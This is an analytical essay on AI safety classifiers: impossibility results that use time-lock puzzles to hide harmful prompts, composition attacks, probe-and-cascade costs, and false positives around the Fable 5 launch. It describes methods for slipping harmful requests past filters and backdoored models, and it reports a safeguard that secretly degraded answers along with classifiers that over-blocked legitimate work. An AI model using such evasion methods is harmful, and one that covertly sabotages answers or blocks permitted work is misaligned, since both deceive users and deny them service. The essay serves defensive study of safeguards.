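How much a user gains by dividing a dangerous project into innocent-looking parts depends on what they already know. Every dangerous text is made of harmless letters, but someone who knew how to arrange them would already have the text. The method helps most when the parts are hard to make but easy to assemble. An experienced malware author could probably use it, but a novice trying to build a weapon would find it much harder to divide the project.

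Composition still seems a bigger practical problem than undecidability, because it requires no codes or strange programs and developers can't fix it by making a classifier better at judging single exchanges. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely more on access controls and user monitoring.

### The limit on weaker classifiers

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a different kind of limit, which comes from the gap in computing power between a classifier and the model it guards. Their main theorem is about an input classifier, and it makes these assumptions:

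- Some prompts cause the model to produce harmful output.
- The classifier's developers can send the model test prompts, but the classifier has no access to the model's weights (its learned parameters) or its internal workings.
- Honest users send a wide variety of prompts, and the classifier has to let nearly all of them through.
- If the model takes t steps of computation per token, the classifier takes far fewer than t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

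If ε were 0.5 and the model took a million steps, the classifier would have to manage with far fewer than a thousand.

Under these conditions, for any model there is a modified version and a way of disguising harmful prompts so that no classifier within the time limit can tell them from honest ones much better than by guessing. The modified model responds to a disguised prompt as the original would respond to the plain harmful request, and it treats almost all honest prompts normally.

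The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message so that making the puzzle is quick but opening it takes a long time, even with many processors working in parallel. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the standard version in 1996. The solver starts with a number r, squares it t times, and after each squaring keeps only the remainder on division by n, which is the product of two secret primes p and q. The solution is

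r^(2^t) mod n

Anyone who knows p and q can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after dividing by (p − 1)(q − 1). In a toy case with p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent is 1,024 and its remainder after dividing by 60 is 4, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16. A solver who knows only that n = 77 has to do all ten squarings to get the same answer. In a real puzzle, n is too large to factor and t may be in the billions.

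Ball and colleagues lock the harmful request in a puzzle that takes time to solve, then hide the puzzle in the random choices that go into writing an ordinary-looking prompt. The modified model has enough time to recover and solve the puzzle, but the classifier doesn't, so it can't tell that the prompt contains anything unusual.

Ball and colleagues also prove a similar limit for filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, assuming that someone can make watermarks that survive the rewriting. If the model has been modified to share a secret key with the attacker, even a classifier more powerful than the model can fail. This amounts to a planted back door, which should worry a company that downloads someone else's model more than one that trains its own.

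### What the theorem leaves open

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result by presenting it as applying to any system that relies on filters. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, who helped prove the theorem, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out that it doesn't show that a given honestly trained model can be jailbroken. The proof builds a new model that looks for hidden puzzles in every prompt. Ordinary models don't do this, so a user would have to ask for the decoding openly, and a classifier can learn to flag such requests.

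The contrived model matters more to outsiders. The published version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) argues that an outside body may have to filter a model it can't inspect, so its filter has to work whatever is inside. This is a good argument for giving auditors access to a model's internals, but it applies less to a company that runs both the classifier and the model.

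The theorem doesn't establish Ball and colleagues' further conclusion that the resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability. A classifier that takes a tenth as many steps as the model is weaker, but for large t it takes many more than t^ε steps, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Only steps that must happen one after another count in the theorem. Ball and colleagues mention Llama Guard 4 as an example of a classifier much smaller than the models it guards, but a larger model does much of its extra work in parallel. The difference in computation that the theorem describes is more like the one between a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers and a classifier that gives a one-word verdict.

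The theorem also doesn't measure how often classifiers fail, how much work an attacker needs to do, or whether the answers would be useful. Answering those questions takes experiments. In a small one by Ball and colleagues, encoding known jailbreak prompts raised the share that got past Llama Guard 2 from 34% to between 66% and 88%. The classifier failed to decode prompts that a stronger model can decode, but the encodings were simple enough for a small classifier to learn to recognise, so the experiment is weak evidence that the failure is unavoidable.

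### Do the assumptions survive the results of 2026?

The proof would fail if a classifier could solve the puzzles quickly, for example by factoring n. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so it's unclear from the announcement whether the squaring puzzle is any weaker.

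Even a faster way to factor large numbers might not help classifiers much. A bank's encryption has to withstand years of work by large computers, while the puzzle only has to withstand a classifier for the fraction of a second it spends on a prompt. If a data centre could factor n in an hour, the bank's encryption would no longer be secure, but the classifier would still be too slow to solve the puzzle.

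Some newer time-lock puzzles rely instead on Learning With Errors, a problem about solving equations that contain small random errors. It is part of lattice cryptography, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured versions of such problems, including Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer with many more atoms than the observable universe contains.

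In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) quotes in full, Anthropic says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, but that three companion papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones. Puzzles based on unstructured lattices therefore look slightly safer than before. In 2025, Ball and colleagues left open whether such puzzles could replace squaring in the theorem. In the 2026 version, they state that any time-lock puzzle can be used if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, although the construction they spell out still uses squaring.

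Cryptographers can't entirely avoid assumptions of this kind. Ananth and Lin (2026), in *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model*, note that an idealised random function isn't enough to build an ordinary time-lock puzzle. They use a quantum state as the puzzle instead, but a user can't send a quantum state to a chatbot as text.

The theorem therefore still stands. Even if someone broke every time-lock puzzle, weak classifiers would remain unreliable, because real jailbreaks don't depend on hard cryptography. Quanta Magazine describes a jailbreak that used a simple disguise to get past the filters of several commercial chatbots.

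### Which defences remain?

The table shows which defences could still work against the two main problems, if each is used alone.

| Defence | Can it stop a request hidden in a time-lock puzzle? | Can it stop a user who collects harmless parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Much faster input classifier | No | No |
| Classifier as powerful as the model | Possibly | No, if it judges each conversation separately |
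| Exchange classifier | Yes, if the harm is visible in the reply | No, if it judges each conversation separately |
| Probe on the model's activations | Possibly | No, if it judges each conversation separately |
| Linking a user's conversations | Not by itself | Sometimes, if the parts form a pattern |
| Limits on attempts | Only while the attacker is still searching for a method | It slows the user down |

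Reading the reply helps because the modified model in the main theorem answers the hidden request in plain words. In a separate theorem, Ball and colleagues show that an output filter can miss harm even if it reads both the prompt and the reply and has more computing power than the model. But the harm in that theorem appears only when someone acts on the reply. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. They accept that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise, and detailed weapons instructions are probably closer to that case. But a hidden request could also ask for a disguised reply, and the classifier might then recognise neither.

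A probe may be able to detect the request without repeating the work of solving the puzzle, because once the model has solved it, the request is present somewhere in the model's computation. The main theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a classifier with no access to the model's internals. But the probe isn't guaranteed to work. A model built to deceive might hide the request from the probe too, and Glukhov and colleagues expect that it would be hard to prove such methods reliable.

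Marinov and Fitzgerald give two reasons not to rely on a classifier as powerful as the model: a developer could use the classifier in place of the untrusted model, and the classifier would need aligning too. Both reasons are weaker when the concern is misuse, because the company largely trusts its model and is worried about its users. A second copy of the model could do the checking, and giving a yes-or-no verdict is a narrower job than answering every question. The main obstacle is the cost of running that second copy.

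Limits on attempts work best before an attacker has found a reliable method. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account closed, and finding a working jailbreak takes 500 attempts. If the attempts are independent, one account has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of lasting that long. The attacker can open more accounts, but that takes time and money. The limits are much less effective once the attacker has prompts that the classifier flags no more often than legitimate ones.

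Rice's theorem also means that no antivirus program can recognise every virus. Companies still use antivirus software because it stops many attacks and makes the rest harder. A content classifier can be worth having for the same reason. But making attacks harder is a much more acceptable goal for spam than for biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic.

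## What does thorough inspection cost, and how can the cost be cut?

A developer could close many of the gaps described so far by having a second model, as capable as the one it guards, read every exchange in full. Kramár and colleagues estimate that this could double the cost of running the service. Much cheaper arrangements protect almost as well in tests, but they all leave most of the traffic to a weaker classifier.

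### Computation and delay

Checking an exchange takes computation, which the company pays for, and can delay the answer. A developer can often reduce one without reducing the other. For example, if the hospital's assistant checks the nurse's question while the guarded model is already working on the answer, the check adds almost no delay but takes as much computation as before. A tiny classifier takes negligible computation, but if the software holds the answer back until the classifier has read all of it, the nurse has to wait for the model to finish writing before seeing any of it.

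Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* also distinguishes input checks from output checks. Input checks can often run before or alongside the main model, while output checks may require the software to hold text back. An input check that blocks a request early can save money because the main model doesn't have to answer.

Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, timed a range of classifiers on 450 prompts, after 20 warm-up requests that it didn't count. It ran nearly all of the classifiers on its own high-end NVIDIA chips but reached OpenAI's moderation model over the internet, so their timings aren't fully comparable. Because the test included no replies and sent prompts one at a time, it provides little evidence about output checks, where delay is hardest to hide, or about what happens when thousands of requests arrive at once.

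According to NVIDIA's published figures for its own guardrail software, the first layer of checks added about half a second of delay and raised the share of policy violations detected from 75% to 83%. Further layers brought detection close to 99% with little extra delay, presumably because they ran alongside the first. Text generation slowed from 112.9 to 98.7 tokens per second, so a 500-token reply would take 5.1 seconds instead of 4.4.

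### Showing a reply before the verdict

Suppose a guarded model writes a 600-token reply at 100 tokens per second, and each check takes a tenth of a second. The developer has three options:

- Hold back the whole reply. The user waits 6.1 seconds and then sees everything at once.
- Hold back batches of 50 tokens. The first words appear after 0.6 seconds, and the rest follows without further pauses because each check finishes before the next batch is ready.
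- Show every token immediately and check in the background. The user doesn't wait, but about 60 tokens of harmful text can reach the screen before the software stops the reply.

Deleting text after the user has seen it doesn't help much, since the user may have copied it. OpenAI accepted a small risk of this kind with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its users. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), users could briefly see forbidden biological information in a summary of the model's reasoning, or in the record of its steps, even when the final answer was blocked. OpenAI thinks this information is unlikely to be detailed enough to do harm.

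Checking in batches can also miss harmful content, because batches read separately may each look harmless, like the chunks of a long document. A classifier that reads the whole reply so far avoids this problem but can still react too late. For example, a reply might list quantities and temperatures first and name the product only in the last line, when everything else is already on the screen. Only holding back the whole reply prevents that. A developer could do this for dangerous subjects and stream everything else.

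### How much of a reply is enough?

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, from October 2026, measured how early a classifier can recognise a harmful reply. Seven open models answered about 6,000 prompts, producing 41,944 prompt-reply pairs, 3.7% of them harmful. The researchers trained five classifiers on complete replies, then tested them on the first 10% of each reply, the first 20%, and so on.

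After reading the first 30% of the reply, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-reply score. Llama Guard 3 scored about 0.05 with the prompt alone, 0.78 with 30% of the reply and 0.885 with all of it. For four of the five classifiers, most of the improvement came within the first 10% of the reply, probably because a model's opening words tend to show whether it is refusing.

Training a classifier on incomplete replies may work even better. The study cites a 2025 monitor that was trained with a label for every token. It scored at least 0.95 on a version of F1 after reading, on average, 18% of a reply.

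These results don't justify checking only the first third of a reply. Harmful material can come later, as the researchers acknowledge, and a user who knows about the early check can ask for a harmless introduction. A reply's final length also isn't known while it is being generated, so a live system can't identify the 30% point. The researchers didn't run a complete system that decides at each point whether to stop or continue. Such a system would have more false positives than a single check at the same threshold, because every extra check is another chance to flag a harmless reply.

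Early stopping wouldn't save much computation either. If harmful replies are of average length, stopping each one 30% of the way through would cut the text the models write by about 2.6% (70% of the 3.7% of replies that are harmful). The main benefit is that users see less harmful text.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade saves computation by having a cheap classifier read everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a costlier one. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share p of the traffic, the average cost is

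c₁ + p · c₂

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, both stages were exchange classifiers made from language models. The first cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage's cost is 1, the total is

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The cascade therefore costs 43% as much as running the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that cost (0.33 / 0.43).

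The first stage can have many false positives because its flags don't block anyone. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal red-teaming data. It flagged 10% of traffic, and a product that refused that much would be close to useless. The second stage cleared nearly all of those exchanges, and the system as a whole refused only 0.036% of real requests.

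The new system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier it replaced. Most of that saving came from the second stage's newer model and faster software, which by themselves made it three times cheaper than the old classifier. The cascade contributed a further factor of 1.8, less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts, perhaps because of rounding or overheads that the formula leaves out.

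Passing on less traffic would have saved little. Even if the first stage had passed on nothing, the cost would have fallen only from 0.43 to 0.33. To save much more, Anthropic needed a cheaper first stage.

### How to train a probe for streaming

A linear probe is a natural choice because it reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed. A language model processes each token in a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces its own activations. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all layers at token t into one long list ψₜ and apply the probe's weights W and constant b to it:

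zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

The probe produces a raw score, or logit, which is positive if it rates the text as more likely harmful than harmless and negative if the reverse. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe that used every layer, and more got past probes that used fewer layers.

A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless text, so during training the researchers average the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

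z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Much shorter and much longer windows both worked worse. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it has to store only one number.

As with the first output classifier, the harder problem is that each training example has only one label, while the probe has to score every token. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless explanation of how vaccines work, after which one moves on to weapons and the other ends. If every token counts equally in training, the opening is treated as harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The score that best fits both is 0.5, so in live use the probe would also give about 0.5 to harmless exchanges about vaccines.

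Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the tokens that look most harmful to the probe. The training process minimises a weighted sum of the errors at each token:

loss = sum of wₜ · error(label, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / (sum of exp(z̄) over all tokens)

Here σ turns a logit into a probability. Suppose the averaged logits at three points in an exchange are −4, −4 and 3. Their exponentials are about 0.02, 0.02 and 20, so the third point gets 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, this weighting barely penalizes the probe for treating the opening as harmless, which it was. It heavily penalizes the 3 if the exchange is harmless, which is appropriate because one confident false alarm is enough to stop a reply.

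This worked better than the method Sharma and colleagues used for the first output classifier, which gradually switched to the highest score so far. Averaging and weighting each helped on its own, and combining them worked best.

The probe itself needs very little computation. For a guarded model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, it does one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many. But a developer needs access to the guarded model's activations to use a probe, and has to train a new one for each new model. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so there is good reason not to let it block people by itself.

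### Why two different classifiers beat one

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. It did almost as well as a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and averaging the two logits worked much better than using either one alone. Averaging two text classifiers of different sizes helped only modestly.

The likely reason is that the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. When the researchers ranked the exchanges by score, the probe's ranking agreed less with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 10% when they miss the same attacks, but only 1% when their misses are unrelated. Real classifiers fall somewhere in between.

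The researchers chose the best weighting of the two scores using the same exchanges they tested it on, which slightly inflates the result. This probably doesn't matter much, since a plain 50:50 average did nearly as well.

Anthropic's production system puts these pieces together. The probe scores every exchange as the guarded model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

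final score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · text classifier

In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of all traffic to the text classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

| System | Computing cost | Share sent to the second stage | Real traffic refused |
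|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | – | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | – | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | about 10% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | about 5.5% | 0.050% |

The production system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier and about one-eighth as much as the first cascade. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. If the separate classifiers in the table add the same percentage, the production system adds less than 1%.

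The probe costs almost nothing, so nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the second stage. Halving the share of traffic that the probe escalates would now cut the total cost almost in half, whereas halving escalations in the first cascade would have saved only about 12%.

The saving doesn't seem to have weakened the system. Red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, whereas at the first cascade's rate they would have found 1.7 on average. The test is too small to establish that the system improved.

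### Other ways to divide the work

Kramár and colleagues apply two thresholds to the probe's score. Their system lets an exchange through if the score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends only the uncertain cases to a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. It can be more accurate than Flash alone because the probe is apparently more reliable than Flash when the probe's score is very low or very high.

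OpenAI screens all of ChatGPT agent's traffic for biological threats in two stages, covering user messages, calls to outside tools and the final output. A fast classifier first decides whether a piece of text is about biology, without judging whether it is an attack. If it is about biology, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, decides which category of biological threat the text falls into, if any.

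Recognising biology is simpler than recognising a disguised attack, and the verdict doesn't depend on whether the user claims a good purpose. But every biology student's homework then goes to the more compute-intensive stage. Anthropic's probe can filter out most of that homework, but classifying each exchange is harder.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computation in some launches. OpenAI often starts a new product with strict policies and a lot of checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. It also runs some checks in the background while the user carries on, which cuts the delay but not the computation. The model that uses the most computation isn't always the most accurate. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its open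 reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard, when that model works directly from a written policy.

A team from the Indian university BITS Pilani and the company Trustwise tried to avoid specialised hardware for most requests. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, describe a three-stage input classifier called GuardChain:

1. A list of text patterns catches the crudest attacks in under a thousandth of a second.
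2. A classifier that runs on an ordinary processor scores the prompt from the frequency of words and word fragments. It blocks the prompt if the score is above 0.65 and allows it if the score is below 0.35.
3. A small language model, running on a graphics processor (GPU), decides the cases in between.

Only 1.9% of prompts from the same sources as the training data reached the third stage. Majhi and colleagues estimate that a million requests cost $2.77 with the second-stage classifier alone, $6.80 with the small language model and $13.54 with a larger one. The estimates are for a machine that handles one request at a time. GPUs normally process many together, so the real difference in cost is probably smaller.

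The text-pattern stage, which uses the least compute, made the results worse. The second-stage classifier scored an F1 of 0.968 alone but only 0.909 with the patterns in front of it, presumably because they blocked harmless prompts that contained suspicious phrases. Adding the GPU stage raised the score only to 0.911, since so few prompts reached it.

### What the first stage misses

If an exchange has to look suspicious to the first stage before the second stage reads it, the cascade can't catch more than the first stage does. The share of harmful exchanges it catches is

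(share the first stage passes on) × (share of those that the second stage flags)

OpenAI set its topic filter to catch at least 95% of biology-related content and measured 96.0%. In a separate test, the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the harmful content. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of about 80% for the combined system, but the real figure could well be higher because OpenAI filled the second test with difficult cases, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. Improving the reasoning model would not help catch harmful content in the 4% of biology content that the filter misses, because the model never receives it.

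The losses can be far larger when traffic differs from the training data. Majhi and colleagues tested GuardChain on 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts from five sources that the second-stage classifier hadn't seen in training. It classified 72.2% of the attacks as harmless with high confidence, so the GPU model never read them. Many of the words were new to the classifier and had almost no effect on its score. Larger classifiers also rely on surface cues, but to a lesser degree.

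The full pipeline scored an F1 of 0.573 on this test, while the GPU model alone scored 0.981. A classifier that flagged everything would have scored 0.985, so the GPU model's score is less impressive than it looks. The researchers also seem to have used one version of the GPU model throughout, and its training may have included prompts from these sources. But even a perfect third stage could not have caught attacks that never reached it.

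Escalating more cases helps somewhat. The pipeline's F1 rose from 0.478 to 0.573 when the second stage passed on cases scoring between 0.35 and 0.65 instead of only those between 0.45 and 0.55. The underlying problem is that a cascade relies on the earlier classifier having low confidence when it is wrong, and on unfamiliar attacks this one was often wrong with high confidence.

Length can have the same effect. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, in which a harmful request came before, after or inside large amounts of ordinary code.

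| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the whole prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Improved probe, highest average in any 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first probe fails because averaging dilutes the signal. If 100 harmful tokens score +10 each and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt score −2, the average is about −1.999, almost the same as without the attack. Taking the highest running average avoids this, but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to produce a stray high score. The improved probe also learns how much weight to give each token within a window, and it handles both harmful and harmless long prompts fairly well. Training a probe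 directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

A developer who tested only short prompts would have seen the first probe miss about one attack in seven and might have considered it good enough for a first stage. On long prompts, the cascade would then have missed nearly every attack, however good its second stage was. Anthropic's probe doesn't average over the whole exchange, so it shouldn't suffer from this dilution. But Cunningham and colleagues cut their test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so their comparison of probes and text classifiers is weak evidence about much longer ones.

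A service can find such failures by sending the second stage a random sample of the exchanges that the first stage has passed. Based on Anthropic's figures, a 1% sample would increase the second stage's workload by about 17%, and the check could run in the background without delaying anyone. But harmful exchanges are rare. If the first stage missed one in every 100,000 exchanges, a 1% sample of a million would probably contain none of the misses. A service with a billion exchanges could expect about 100 misses in its sample, enough to show what kind of attack the first stage overlooks and to start retraining it.

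## How many legitimate requests are blocked, and is the price justified?

In a hypothetical example, a classifier screens a million exchanges, ten of which are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful ones, or nine, and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, or about 500. Anthropic's production system flagged about the same share of real traffic. In the example, about 98% of the flags are wrong.

Blocking about 56 harmless exchanges for every harmful one stopped may still be justified. If the harmful one would have helped someone build a weapon, few people would object. But the last few catches can add far more wrong flags than the average catch. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold until the classifier catches the tenth harmful exchange too, and the false positive rate rises to 1%. The classifier now flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges, roughly 9,500 more than before, to catch one more harmful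 one.

Anthropic knowingly accepted a trade of this kind when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### A wide margin at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which was available only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, new classifiers on Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests on most of these subjects went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

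Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin" and reports that Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier launch. The margin catches harmful requests that look slightly safer than they are. It also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks, which may unlock only requests inside the margin.

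In July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block on Fable 5.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
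| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis | Allow |

A tester hired by a bank to break into its network is doing legitimate work, but the policy is to block the tester's request. Because the policy calls for the block, it doesn't count as a false positive. Fable 5 therefore turned away more legitimate requests than any false positive rate suggests.

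At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, even though they blocked most requests about biology and chemistry.

Complaints began within a day of Fable 5's launch. Security specialist Matt Suiche objected that the model treated a request for secure code as cybersecurity work and switched to a weaker model. "It seems to be keyword based," he said in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also triggered a switch the day after launch, though it soon got a normal answer. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability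 limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

These examples don't establish that the classifiers were matching keywords. If Anthropic trained a classifier to flag most biology, then it followed that crude rule correctly when it flagged "What is protein?" The complaint about secure code is better evidence, because Anthropic lists secure coding as benign. But a classifier that interpreted the request correctly could still have blocked it if the margin was wide enough. Distinguishing keyword matching from a wide margin would require testing pairs of requests with the same purpose but different vocabulary, and nobody seems to have published such a test on Fable 5.

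### A safeguard that users couldn't see

When someone asked Fable 5 for help with frontier AI development, such as the infrastructure for training large models, Anthropic's safeguard originally let the model answer but deliberately made the answer worse without telling the user. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* lists the methods as changes to the prompt, adjustments to the model's activations and light fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

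Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a written ban is least effective against people who are willing to break it.

Goldman describes the protest that followed. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secrecy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research while holding others back. Anthropic apologised the day after launch. Since June 11, its system card has described a visible switch to an Opus model instead, but the EconoTimes article from late November still presents the hidden version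 as current.

The safeguard would have affected about 300 requests in a million, fewer than the 500 wrong flags in the opening example. Critics objected mainly to its secrecy. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the request, use another model or complain, and complaints help the developer find false positives. Without a notice, a researcher comparing models may publish scores that are too low, and a student may abandon a method that works. Users whose requests were never affected also have reason to suspect the safeguard whenever they get a poor answer.

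Anthropic visibly blocks requests related to biological weapons and cyberattacks, even though a determined person can learn from a visible block where the boundary is. The stakes there seem at least as high as in AI development, so concealing the boundary is a weak reason to hide a safeguard on AI development.

### The Amazon report

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the government reasoned that if researchers in the US could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

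Anthropic then tested other models on the same material and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, according to CyberScoop. One of them, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, argued that defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster.

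The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often.

The 99% figure is for one known technique, so it doesn't measure what share of all harmful requests the classifier catches. Anthropic says the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could do. The retraining therefore probably prevented little direct harm, and it interfered with debugging, which Anthropic lists as benign. Its main benefit may have been helping to persuade the government to lift the controls. That mattered a lot to users who had lost the model entirely, but it isn't evidence that the wider block made anyone safer.

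Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If both versions received the same praise, we can learn little from it about how much protection was gained in exchange for the extra false positives.

### Did the August rules cut false positives for free?

The new biology rules of August 7, by contrast, cut switches to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the rewritten rules, which describe harmless uses in detail. It expected far fewer switches on everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and more help for clinicians. Questions like the nurse's about a patient's potassium should now get through.

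Anthropic gives no detection rate for either version, so readers can't tell whether this improvement came at the expense of missing more harmful requests. It says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. That could describe a classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests or one that catches 95%, which would miss five times as many.

The 85% drop could have several causes. The classifier may have got better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones. Anthropic may also have moved the boundary so that more requests pass, or changed which subjects it blocks. Its diagram of the update shows the boundary moving towards the harmful end, and the caption describes the classifier as making finer distinctions. All three changes probably contributed, but only the first is an improvement in accuracy.

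There is still good reason to think that much of the reduction in blocking did not weaken protection. The launch classifier blocked questions unrelated to weapons work, and an answer to "What is protein?" doesn't help an attacker. A list of harmless topics also made Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers more robust, which supports the same conclusion.

However, Anthropic's own case for the safety margin gives reason for doubt. If a wide margin catches weak jailbreaks, a narrower one catches fewer, unless the classifier has improved enough to compensate. The new rules also allow more clinical questions, so attackers can disguise harmful requests as more kinds of permitted question. Undisguised test questions wouldn't reveal this problem. Red teamers would have to try the same disguised requests on the old and new classifiers, and Anthropic hasn't published such a comparison for biology.

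The August update therefore shows that better rules can remove many false positives. It is plausible but unproven that they did so without missing more harmful requests. A basic check would need only about 300 harmful test requests for each version to give Anthropic an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 99% to 95%. Anthropic could publish the two rates without revealing any of the requests.

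### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic reported that, with Fable 5.1, its cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Elsewhere in the same announcement, it calls this 60% fewer false positives. But part of the drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Another part may have only reversed the increase in July, since Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5".

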